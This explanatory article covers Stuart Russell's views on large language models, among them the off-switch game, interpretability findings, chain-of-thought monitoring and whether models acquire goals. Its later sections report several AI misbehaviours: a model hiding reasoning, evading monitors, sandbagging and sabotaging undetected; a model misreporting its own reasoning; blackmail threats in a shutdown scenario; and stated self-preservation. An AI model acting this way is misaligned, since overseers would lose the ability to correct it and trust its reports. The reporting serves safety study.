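# Stuart Russell on large language models since ChatGPT

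## Who is Stuart Russell, and what did he argue before ChatGPT?

Stuart Russell, born in England in 1962, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, where he holds the Smith-Zadeh Chair in Engineering. He studied physics at Oxford and took his doctorate at Stanford. He and Peter Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than 1,500 universities in 135 countries use it, according to the Bennett School's biography *Stuart Russell*. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a Berkeley research centre that works on keeping AI systems beneficial to people, in 2016, according to TIME. He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which, according to Surf Wiki, he founded.

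Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Russell has spoken often about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind it. An LLM is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. Russell believes that nobody understands these models, that they may acquire goals of their own, that they are probably only one piece of general intelligence, and that companies release them recklessly. He already had a theory of how AI could go wrong before ChatGPT was released.

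### The argument of *Human Compatible*

The first edition of the textbook, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. By 2013, as Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019), he had come to think this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. Researchers had always aimed at general-purpose AI, often called AGI, by which he means machines that match or exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension. Hardly any of them had asked what would happen if they succeeded. He compared this neglect to humanity sending an out-of-office reply to an alien civilisation that had emailed to say it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought AGI still required several breakthroughs and called success within a few years quite unlikely.

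His diagnosis starts from the long-held view among philosophers and economists that people are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. A machine has no objectives to begin with, so people supply one, such as checkmate or a destination on a map, and the machine works out how to reach it. Russell calls this the standard model of AI. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he points out that control theorists, statisticians and economists work the same way, each with a fixed quantity to minimise or maximise.

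Russell's textbook taught the standard model. In an interview for *TI pioneer* on ERR Novaator, the science site of Estonia's public broadcaster, he admitted that when he wrote the first edition he had missed the model's flaw, which is that in the real world nobody can fit everything that matters into one measure of performance.

Russell uses the term "King Midas problem" for the harm that a capable machine does when it pursues a wrongly specified objective. Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, got exactly that, and starved. In lecture slides from 2020, hosted by TU Wien, Russell wrote, "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!" A more capable machine does more harm because it finds more extreme ways to meet the objective as written.

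His usual example is the social media feed. Companies set an algorithm to maximise clicks, which it can do by showing people things they like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. In the book, Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but the evidence is thin for such a large claim. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, could cite only theoretical analysis and simulations to show that algorithms change people in this way, and he said that the companies' secrecy prevented large-scale experiments.

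Russell argues, in a passage quoted by a reviewer for AI and Faith, that the standard model can still work if the objective is certain to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. A chess program meets both conditions, but he expects powerful machines working in the real world to meet neither.

### Why a machine might disable its off switch

A robot with the fixed objective of fetching coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so disabling its off switch is a useful step towards that objective. The argument doesn't assume that the robot is hostile or has a survival instinct. It applies to almost any objective, because a machine can achieve few objectives while it is switched off.

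*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned this into a small mathematical game. A robot is considering an action worth some amount U to a human, where U may be negative. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch. A robot that is certain of U never gains by waiting. If it rates the action as good, the best the human can do is agree, and any chance that she presses the switch by mistake makes acting at once the better choice.

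Russell's remedy is to take the certainty away. *Human Compatible* sets out three principles, which he means as guidance for developers and not as rules to code into a machine:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. What people do is the machine's final source of evidence about what they prefer.

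Russell deliberately left out a principle of self-preservation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he contrasted his principles with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence, and called that law strictly unnecessary. A machine that serves human preferences already has a reason to keep itself working for as long as people want it to.

The formal version of the principles is the assistance game. A person and a machine play it together, and both are scored on how well things go for the person, but only the person knows what she prefers. The machine starts with a probability for each thing she might want and revises these probabilities as it observes her. A robot that watches someone's morning routine can learn that she likes coffee and make it without being asked. The machine also treats instructions as evidence, but not as conclusive evidence,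 which is Russell's answer to the problem of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want".

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reproduces a worked example from the book. Rob, a software assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

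- If Rob books without asking, the expected value is the midpoint of the range, 10.
- If Rob does nothing, the value is 0.
- If Rob proposes the booking and waits, Alice approves whenever its value to her is positive. That happens with probability 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses and the value is 0. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking beats acting by 8 points, because Alice's refusal removes exactly the cases in which the booking would have hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. With a rational human, the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

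Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

Here E stands for an average and P for a probability. Δ is the smaller of the benefit the robot expects from the good cases and the harm it expects from the bad ones. For the hotel these are 18 and 8, so Δ is 8. As long as the robot gives some probability to both kinds of case, Δ is above zero and the robot does best to leave the switch alone.

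In most decision problems, a machine can replace an uncertain objective with the average of the possibilities and behave exactly as before. This doesn't work when the machine can get more evidence about the objective, such as by seeing a human reach for the off switch.

The result's main assumption, which the 2016 paper acknowledges, is that the human chooses well. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases can have good reason to avoid information, and then it has no incentive to ask the human. Neth also objects that a machine may misread the human's answer.

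The second objection is stronger than it may appear. Neth sets the range at −10 to 90, so Rob is 90 per cent sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking is now worth 40 and asking 40.5. Suppose Rob misreads Alice's answer, whether yes or no, with some fixed probability. Asking stops being worthwhile once that probability passes about 1.2 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent in the original example. So the incentive to defer is most fragile when the machine is confident, which is also when a mistaken machine would most need stopping.

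Russell considers other problems open, including how a machine should weigh many people's preferences against each other and how to keep it from changing those preferences to make them easier to satisfy. There is also a gap between the theory and the systems companies later built. The theorem is about a machine that calculates expected value, and Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to that calculation.

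### How a large language model is made

The basic method behind ChatGPT predates it. Russell told ERR Novaator that the 2020 edition of his textbook, which he and Norvig put together in 2019, already described how to build transformers and train them on huge collections of text, and included sample output from OpenAI's GPT-2. GPT-2 could produce whole paragraphs that seemed sensible, but nobody at the time expected the statements in them to be true.

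In his 2023 testimony, Russell explained the rest for non-specialists, using ChatGPT as the example. A language model describes how likely any sequence of words is. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov began the study of such models in 1913 by counting pairs of letters in a Pushkin text. A bigram model instead uses counts of word pairs, in which "happy birthday" is far more common than "happy under". Text generated from these counts hardly looks like English. A 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the three before it, produces fairly grammatical passages that wander from topic to topic.

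Russell told the senators that ChatGPT 3.5 is "effectively a 3,000-gram language model", because it produces each word based on the preceding 3,000, a stretch of text called the context window. The comparison describes the model's input and output fairly, but it is misleading if it suggests that the model works by counting. Some arithmetic shows why.

A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has 2.5 billion possible pairs. ChatGPT's training text ran to several hundred billion words, enough for each pair to appear about a hundred times on average, so a table of how often each pair occurs is practical. There are about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences of four pieces, roughly ten million times the length of the training text, so most of the table would be empty. For contexts of 3,000 pieces, the number of possible sequences is 50,000^3,000, or about 10^14,097.

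Most of those contexts are gibberish, but even if only two continuations made sense at every step, there would be 2^3,000 sensible contexts, or about 10^903. Apart from stock passages, almost any long context a user gives the model never occurred in training. No table could hold counts for them all, and ChatGPT had 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. It has to generalise, which means computing its prediction from patterns that many texts share. We can't tell from this arithmetic what those patterns are.

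Engineers find the parameter values by trial and correction. Russell describes this as quintillions of "small random adjustments", which is slightly imprecise. The training procedure calculates which way to adjust each parameter to make the word that actually came next more probable, and the randomness is mostly in which piece of text is chosen.

A network with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a phase called supervised fine-tuning. For ChatGPT, pairs of paid workers wrote many thousands of conversations in which one worker asked questions and the other played a polite and helpful machine. Further training on these conversations makes the network likely to follow a question with an answer.

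The last phase in Russell's account is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and in RLHF the reward comes from people's judgements. Thousands of people rank possible answers for accuracy, politeness, appropriateness and avoidance of improper topics, and the system learns from the rankings a measure of quality that it can apply to new answers. Russell told the Senate that without this phase ChatGPT would be prone to racist remarks and would help with bioweapons. RLHF makes such answers rarer but does not eliminate them.

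Russell said a new edition of the textbook would need to cover larger models, more data, the training that follows next-word prediction, and "reasoning", in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. He thought the update would be fairly small.

### His main statements, 2023 to late 2026

- March 2023: Russell signed the open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, as TIME reported.
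- May 2023: He signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- 25 July 2023: Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that LLMs are "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle" and may be forming their own objectives.
- 2023: He told TIME that general-purpose AI now seemed much more likely to arrive before anyone knows how to make it safe.
- 2025: "We don't understand how they work", he said of current AI systems on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, as quoted in The Exposé's *AI expert* (2026), on an otherwise unreliable site.
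- October 2025: He signed a statement against building superintelligence, also according to The Exposé.
- 17 February 2026: Governments are letting companies play Russian roulette with every person on Earth, he said in an interview carried in Lrytas' *Ekspertas* (2026).
- February 2026: He called training LLMs on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe" in New Delhi, as reported in Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).
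- June 2026: Humanity is losing control of the technology, he said in remarks reported under the headline *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026).
- Mid-September 2026: He told NDTV that slowing down is not enough and that AI needs "a barrier across the track".
- Early October 2026: "I think it's about time", he said of OpenAI's decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.
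- Early October 2026: In the same interview he called perfect alignment unattainable and regretted having introduced the term, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026).
- Late 2026: He told ERR Novaator that releasing capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could soon amount to arming billions of people.
- Late 2026: AI systems are already better mathematicians than all the mathematics professors and have "a very strong self-preservation instinct", he said in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*.

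## What does he mean when he says nobody understands language models?

Russell told the Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that deep learning systems, meaning large neural networks like the one behind ChatGPT, are black boxes. He meant that their contents are "largely impossible to understand", which he thought was particularly true of LLMs. The contents are not secret, since an engineer at OpenAI can read every one of ChatGPT's parameters and record every number the network computes to produce its next word.

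He contrasted this with how AI researchers worked for most of the field's history. They split intelligence into parts, worked out each part mathematically and put the parts together, much as aeronautical and nuclear engineers do. They could usually predict how a system would behave and whether a design change would improve it. In end-to-end training, engineers adjust a whole network at once until its outputs are good, and nobody decides what the parts in the middle should do. Some systems, such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, mix the two approaches. AlphaGo searches through possible moves by a method people designed, but uses trained networks to choose which moves to explore and to judge the resulting positions.

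In a footnote, Russell conceded that the ignorance is "not for want of trying". Researchers had written hundreds of papers on the inner workings of LLMs, and those in the new field of mechanistic interpretability were trying to explain systematically how networks produce their behaviour. He compared the field to neuroscience, but with better tools for observation and experiment.

He leaves out these qualifications in interviews. In April 2023 he told Business Today that ChatGPT can write a mathematical proof as a Shakespearean sonnet when a user asks for one, although its training text probably contained nothing like it. He said "we haven't the faintest idea" how it does this (D'Cruze, 2023, *'We haven't the faintest idea'*). When CNN asked him in May 2023 whether we know anything about how LLMs work, he answered, "To a first approximation? No." He added that publishing the models' parameters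 wouldn't help, because the companies can't interpret them either. At a later conference in Munich, he called this the industry's "dirty secret" and said that developers grow these systems rather than design them, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*.

If researchers can explain even a few outputs, "haven't the faintest idea" is false, but "largely impossible to understand" can still be true. The Senate wording is stronger in one respect, because "impossible" seems to rule out progress, but Russell probably didn't intend that. Two months earlier he had told CNN he hoped regulation would make developers take seriously their responsibility to understand their systems, which would make little sense if he thought they couldn't.

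### Three meanings of "understand"

"Understanding" a language model could mean any of these:

- **Knowing how to make one.** Developers know this in detail, and Russell explained it to the senators.
- **Explaining an output.** This means identifying the internal steps that led a model to write one thing and not another. The sonnet example is about this.
- **Predicting behaviour.** This means knowing what a model will do in situations that nobody has tried, or at least what it will never do.

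Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. A developer can know the whole recipe and be unable to explain a single output. A researcher might explain one answer perfectly and still not know how the model would handle the next question. People can also predict things they can't explain. A dog owner, for example, can know that the dog will bark at the postman without knowing any neuroscience.

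Russell told CNN that because we don't know how LLMs work, "there's no way to show" that they and their descendants are safe. His reasoning seems to be as follows. To show that a system is safe, a developer must predict how it will behave in new situations. The developer can work this out from how the system operates, or can test the system and assume that untested cases will resemble the tested ones. Nobody can do the first with an LLM. The second is unreliable because a neural network can perform well in a huge number of cases and then fail badly in an unusual one.

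His best evidence for that last step comes from Go. Russell's research group studied programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average human player could beat them with a legal but unusual style of play that would cause a human opponent no difficulty. He also cited work on image recognition, where invisible changes to a few pixels can make a system label an image as whatever an attacker chooses. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, whom he also cited, showed that a company that trains a network for a customer can hide an undetectable back door in it.

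In all these cases, somebody went looking for a failure or built one in. The examples show that good average performance doesn't rule out bad surprises, but they don't show how common such surprises are in ordinary use.

### What researchers have found inside the models

Researchers have made progress on explaining outputs since 2023. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. A single neuron in such a network usually has several unrelated functions, which makes the network hard to explain. The researchers therefore trained a more readable "replacement model" to imitate parts of Haiku. It has 30 million components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with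 "it".

For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as a graph. The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, they suppressed or strengthened a group of features in Haiku itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph implied.

For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers found that it did this partly in two steps, rather than only by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two-step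 route.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by an unusual method. One set of features estimates the total at about 92. Another uses only the final digits and finds, from what amounts to a memorised table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together these give 95. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it said it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They found no sign that it had. They think Haiku learned to describe addition from texts in which people describe it, while training gave it a different way of doing addition. So a model's own account is poor evidence of how it works.

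The final-digit feature is also active when Haiku predicts the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The finding about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, may be the most useful for Russell's question, because explaining one output helps to predict others. In conversations, Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default. "Known answer" features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress them. Michael Jordan is familiar, so Haiku answers that he plays basketball. Michael Batkin is not, so Haiku replies that it doesn't know his sport. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features, Haiku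 named a sport for Batkin apparently at random. This suggests that a model is especially likely to invent facts about someone whose name is familiar but about whom it has learned little. They found some evidence of this in a case where Haiku gave a false answer when asked for a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar.

They acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Haiku's behaviour they can explain, and even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model is doing. The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another. A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture for a single prompt, and checking it can take longer.

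The researchers see a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important computation, so finding no dangerous mechanism would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. Anthropic wrote in its blog post about the research, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried a different approach with newer Claude models. They looked for internal activity that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every position in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated

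J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. The average covers many positions in a thousand prompts, so J_ℓ describes the usual effect of a change rather than its effect in one text. The researchers then apply J_ℓ to a model's activity at a given moment to get a ranked list of the words that the activity makes the model more likely to write, now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens, and the part of the activity it picks out the J-space.

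In one experiment, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" wasn't in the prompt or in Claude's answer, but it appeared in the J-space partway through processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they replaced "France" with "China", Claude changed its answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude seems to use one representation of the country for all four questions.

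Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether the J-space matters more than other activity. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the representation's variance. Yet when they used it to swap one concept for another, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they used the outside part.

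The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity. That isn't the share of the model's behaviour that the research explains, which depends on the task. According to Anthropic, when the researchers removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was reading a Spanish passage. Claude then said that the passage was in French, but continued it in good Spanish when asked. The lens therefore shows some of the model's reasoning but misses most of what the model does with language.

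The lens has other limitations. It is best at finding concepts that the model can express with a single item in its vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its parameters aren't public, but Anthropic has released code for open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on one of those models.

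Russell's blunt claim is no longer true, if it ever was. Researchers can now explain some outputs and change them in ways they predicted. The version he gave the Senate still fairly describes most of what happens inside a language model, and the companies broadly agree with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". That June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We certainly have not solved interpretability".

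### Reading a model's written reasoning

Developers can also check on a model without understanding its network. They use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, and these models write out their intermediate steps in a text called a chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat.

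It works only if the written reasoning reflects what the network is doing. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku problems that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one case, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. In another, the user suggested a possible final answer, and Haiku worked backwards from it to find a suitable intermediate value, then presented that value as the result of a calculation. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written steps did match its internal ones. These few examples from a small model show that written reasoning is sometimes misleading, but not how often.

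When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

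Even telling Astra about a monitor can make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately, according to OpenAI's technical report on the model, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

The model's design may be part of the reason monitorability fell. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a network passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so some of its reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, criticised the original report in The Information for causing undue alarm and said OpenAI had limited the technique. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, said the company was investigating the reasons for the fall. He wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend because chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", The Stack reported.

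OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

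These are real reasons for reassurance, but they depend partly on the tools that Astra can evade. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which people told the model to do it, so it is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. But a weaker monitor would also be worse at noticing if the model evaded it without being told to. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

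### Is testing enough?

According to Axios, AI companies reply that people don't need to fully understand a technology to control or trust it. Medicine seems to support this. Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they work and are acceptably safe. By this reasoning, an LLM that has passed enough tests should be acceptable too.

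Russell can accept much of this. In his Senate testimony he listed pharmaceuticals among the technologies that governments have regulated reasonably successfully, along with nuclear power, aviation and sandwiches. He drew from them the principle that a provider must show that its product meets specified safety criteria before selling it, and if it can't, "so be it". The provider's evidence need not include an explanation of how the product works.

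He would therefore answer the companies that they haven't provided the evidence. In Munich, according to The New World, he said people accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown, and might accept a one-in-100-million chance of extinction from AI. Some chief executives put the risk nearer one in ten, he said, which is ten million times too high. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the executives' figure is a guess. But nuclear engineers can estimate very small risks because they know how a reactor's parts work and how often each one fails. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an LLM, so companies have to rely on testing.

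Tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Testers who ran a million conversations would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. They would need about three million conversations without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. At a rate of one in a million, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 100 dangerous ones daily.

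Drug trials have the same problem with rare side effects. Regulators deal with it by watching for harm after a drug goes on sale and withdrawing the drug if necessary. This approach is reasonable for many harms that LLMs cause, such as false statements about real people. It is much less suitable for the harm that worries Russell most, a permanent loss of human control, because nobody could withdraw the product afterwards.

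A language model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a drug can't do. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail, but the Jacobian lens picked up the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns and reran the test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail.

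The scenario is contrived, and suppressing the patterns might have affected the model in other ways. Anthropic concluded only that the model may have behaved well originally partly because it recognised a test. Still, this finding challenges the comparison with medicine more directly than any evidence Russell had in 2023. Although testers can rely on a drug trial without knowing how the drug works, they may need to examine a language model's internal activity to tell whether it recognises that it is being tested.

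## Do language models pick up goals by imitating people?

If nobody understands what is inside a network, it could contain unnoticed goals. Russell told the Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that LLMs may be forming objectives of their own and that "we have no way to find out what they are". He meant goals beyond next-word prediction. A network might acquire such goals because they improve its predictions.

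### The argument

Training an LLM on text is a case of imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce another agent's behaviour. Each word a person writes is a decision to use that word in that context, and the model learns to make the same decisions. The rest of Russell's argument is as follows:

1. People write in pursuit of goals, which guide their choice of words. A politician wants to win office, a journalist wants to keep the reader's attention, and someone in a chat room may want a date.
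2. Training adjusts the model until it chooses words much as those people do.
3. A system that had the same goals would be good at choosing the same words.
4. So training probably gives the model such goals.

People write for perhaps thousands of purposes, so Russell thinks a model learns many goals rather than a single overriding one. He thinks it learns them as separate "modes", much as a multilingual model learns separate languages from text that mixes them. Something in a conversation activates a mode, and the model then tends to choose words that further that goal. The goals can conflict, so a model might try to persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

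On the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2023, Russell called it "a reasonable assumption" that models acquire internal goals in training.

The argument's weak point is its inference that a model has people's goals because having them would help it imitate people. A chess commentator can predict a player's moves by knowing that the player wants to win, without caring who wins. Similarly, a model needs information about what a writer wants, but it doesn't obviously need to want the same thing.

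A formula makes the disagreement clearer. If g stands for a goal the writer might have, a good predictor behaves roughly as if it calculated

P(next word | text so far) = Σ_g P(g | text so far) × P(next word | text so far, g)

For each goal the writer might have, the predictor multiplies the probability of that goal by the probability of the next word given that goal, then adds up the results. Russell's "activation" corresponds to a sharp rise in the probability of one goal.

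The rise can reinforce itself, because a chatbot's own sentences become part of the text it is continuing. As an invented example, suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent probability that its side of the conversation comes from someone seeking love, and that such a person is 50 times as likely as anyone else to declare love. The probability rises to about 34 per cent after one declaration and about 96 per cent after a second.

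Russell could say that the model now has the goal, while a critic could say that it is now predicting a person who has the goal. The commentator comparison supports the critic's view, but it misses the important difference that a chatbot sends its predicted words to a real person, whereas a commentator's predictions don't move the pieces.

### Why this could be worse than the King Midas problem

When people give a machine a badly specified objective, they can reread it, find the mistake and correct it. Russell told the senators that "the situation with LLMs is worse", because nobody knows what their objectives are.

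He also expects many of the acquired goals to be unsuitable for a machine. An LLM may reasonably pursue a human-like goal on a user's behalf, such as finding a spouse. But Russell thinks almost any personal goal, whether marriage or wealth and power, would cause problems if a machine pursued it for itself. Even a slight tendency to persuade could matter when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every day. His example is a gradual increase in hostility towards China that makes nuclear war more likely "for no good reason".

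In one respect, though, imitated goals look safer than Midas's wish. Midas came to harm by pursuing one thing to the exclusion of everything else, which people rarely do. Someone who wants to be rich usually also wants friends and wants to stay out of prison. A faithful imitation of that person would have those wishes too, so a perfect imitator of ordinary people should be about as dangerous as they are.

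That is less reassuring if the imitator works far faster than a person, runs in millions of copies or has had further training that rewards it for results. Russell is right that an unknown goal is harder to correct than a known one, but that doesn't mean a model with an unknown goal would behave more extremely.

### The Sydney conversation

Russell's main example dates from February 2023. Microsoft had just added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't yet released. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its developers' code name for it. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours, according to Fortune (2023). Roose (2023) reported in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that it declared its love for him.

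Sydney told Roose that he and his wife didn't love each other and had just had a boring Valentine's Day dinner. Roose then asked for help buying a rake, to see whether Sydney could go back to being a search assistant, and it gave him advice and links. But in their last exchange it wrote, "I just want to love you and be loved by you", according to his article, reposted in Friendly Letter's *A Columnist Meets An AI Chatbot Stalker*.

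Russell thinks something in the conversation activated a "marry me" goal. He told the World Economic Forum that "you could come up with other explanations for it", but found this one the most natural because Sydney kept coming back to the subject.

Persistence after an interruption is a sign of a goal. Another is changing tactics when the first ones fail, and the transcript is less convincing evidence of that. The remark about the dinner looks like an attempt to persuade, but most of the lines Russell quoted to the Senate, such as "You're you, and I'm me," are variations on a single pattern. A person who wanted to win someone over would probably try something else.

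Microsoft had noticed similar behaviour in other long conversations. *The new Bing & Edge*, its post about the first week of testing, reported that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Repetition explains Sydney's persistence better than copying does, because Roose was trying to change the subject. Pages of romantic text were still in the context window, and a question about rakes did little to outweigh them.

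Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, after which the system cleared the context and started again. If Sydney had a goal, it lasted only as long as the text that had activated it, which fits Russell's account of modes.

### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues instead that a chatbot plays a character and has no goals of its own. Its developers start the role with a hidden description of a helpful assistant, which the conversation then extends or overwrites. Other possible characters come from novels, films and news stories. Love triangles are a familiar plot, so a chatbot will play the rejected lover if suitably prompted. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) likewise explains the Roose conversation by comparing it to improvised theatre.

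Shanahan and colleagues go further and argue that the model doesn't even settle on one character. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is asked to think of an object. If the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer, which reveals the object, it will sometimes name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. They think a range of characters that fit the conversation so far remains possible in the same way.

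A single transcript can't show how strongly that goal, or that role, pulled Sydney back to love. Researchers could test this by returning to the point just after the rake question and generating the reply a hundred times. If Sydney came back to love in almost every reply, the pull would be strong. If it did so in only five, Roose had an unusual conversation.

Bing also told one user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, "I would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues point out that nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a human who is afraid of dying, and that stories about machines turning on people to save themselves are common. They say there is "no-one at home" with a need for self-preservation.

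They acknowledge two important limits to their account. It concerns base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, and they say it is unclear how well the comparison holds after that training. They also accept that a system playing a role can still do harm. A chatbot playing a swindler can take real money from a victim if it has access to email and a bank account.

The two accounts therefore imply much of the same danger, but they differ on how widely the behaviour should appear. A role should change when the prompt changes, and developers can try to give the model a better one. A goal that really belonged to the model should show up in many settings, even where the prompt gives no hint of it. The role-play account fits Sydney's behaviour at least as well as Russell's account does, and it assumes less.

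### Tests of shutdown and replacement

In 2025, researchers put models in situations where someone was about to switch them off or replace them. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* summarises the results.

Palisade Research, an independent AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems, told them partway through that the computer would shut down, and checked whether they interfered with the shutdown. In some versions, the researchers also explicitly told the models to allow the shutdown, even if their work was unfinished, and said that this instruction took priority over all others.

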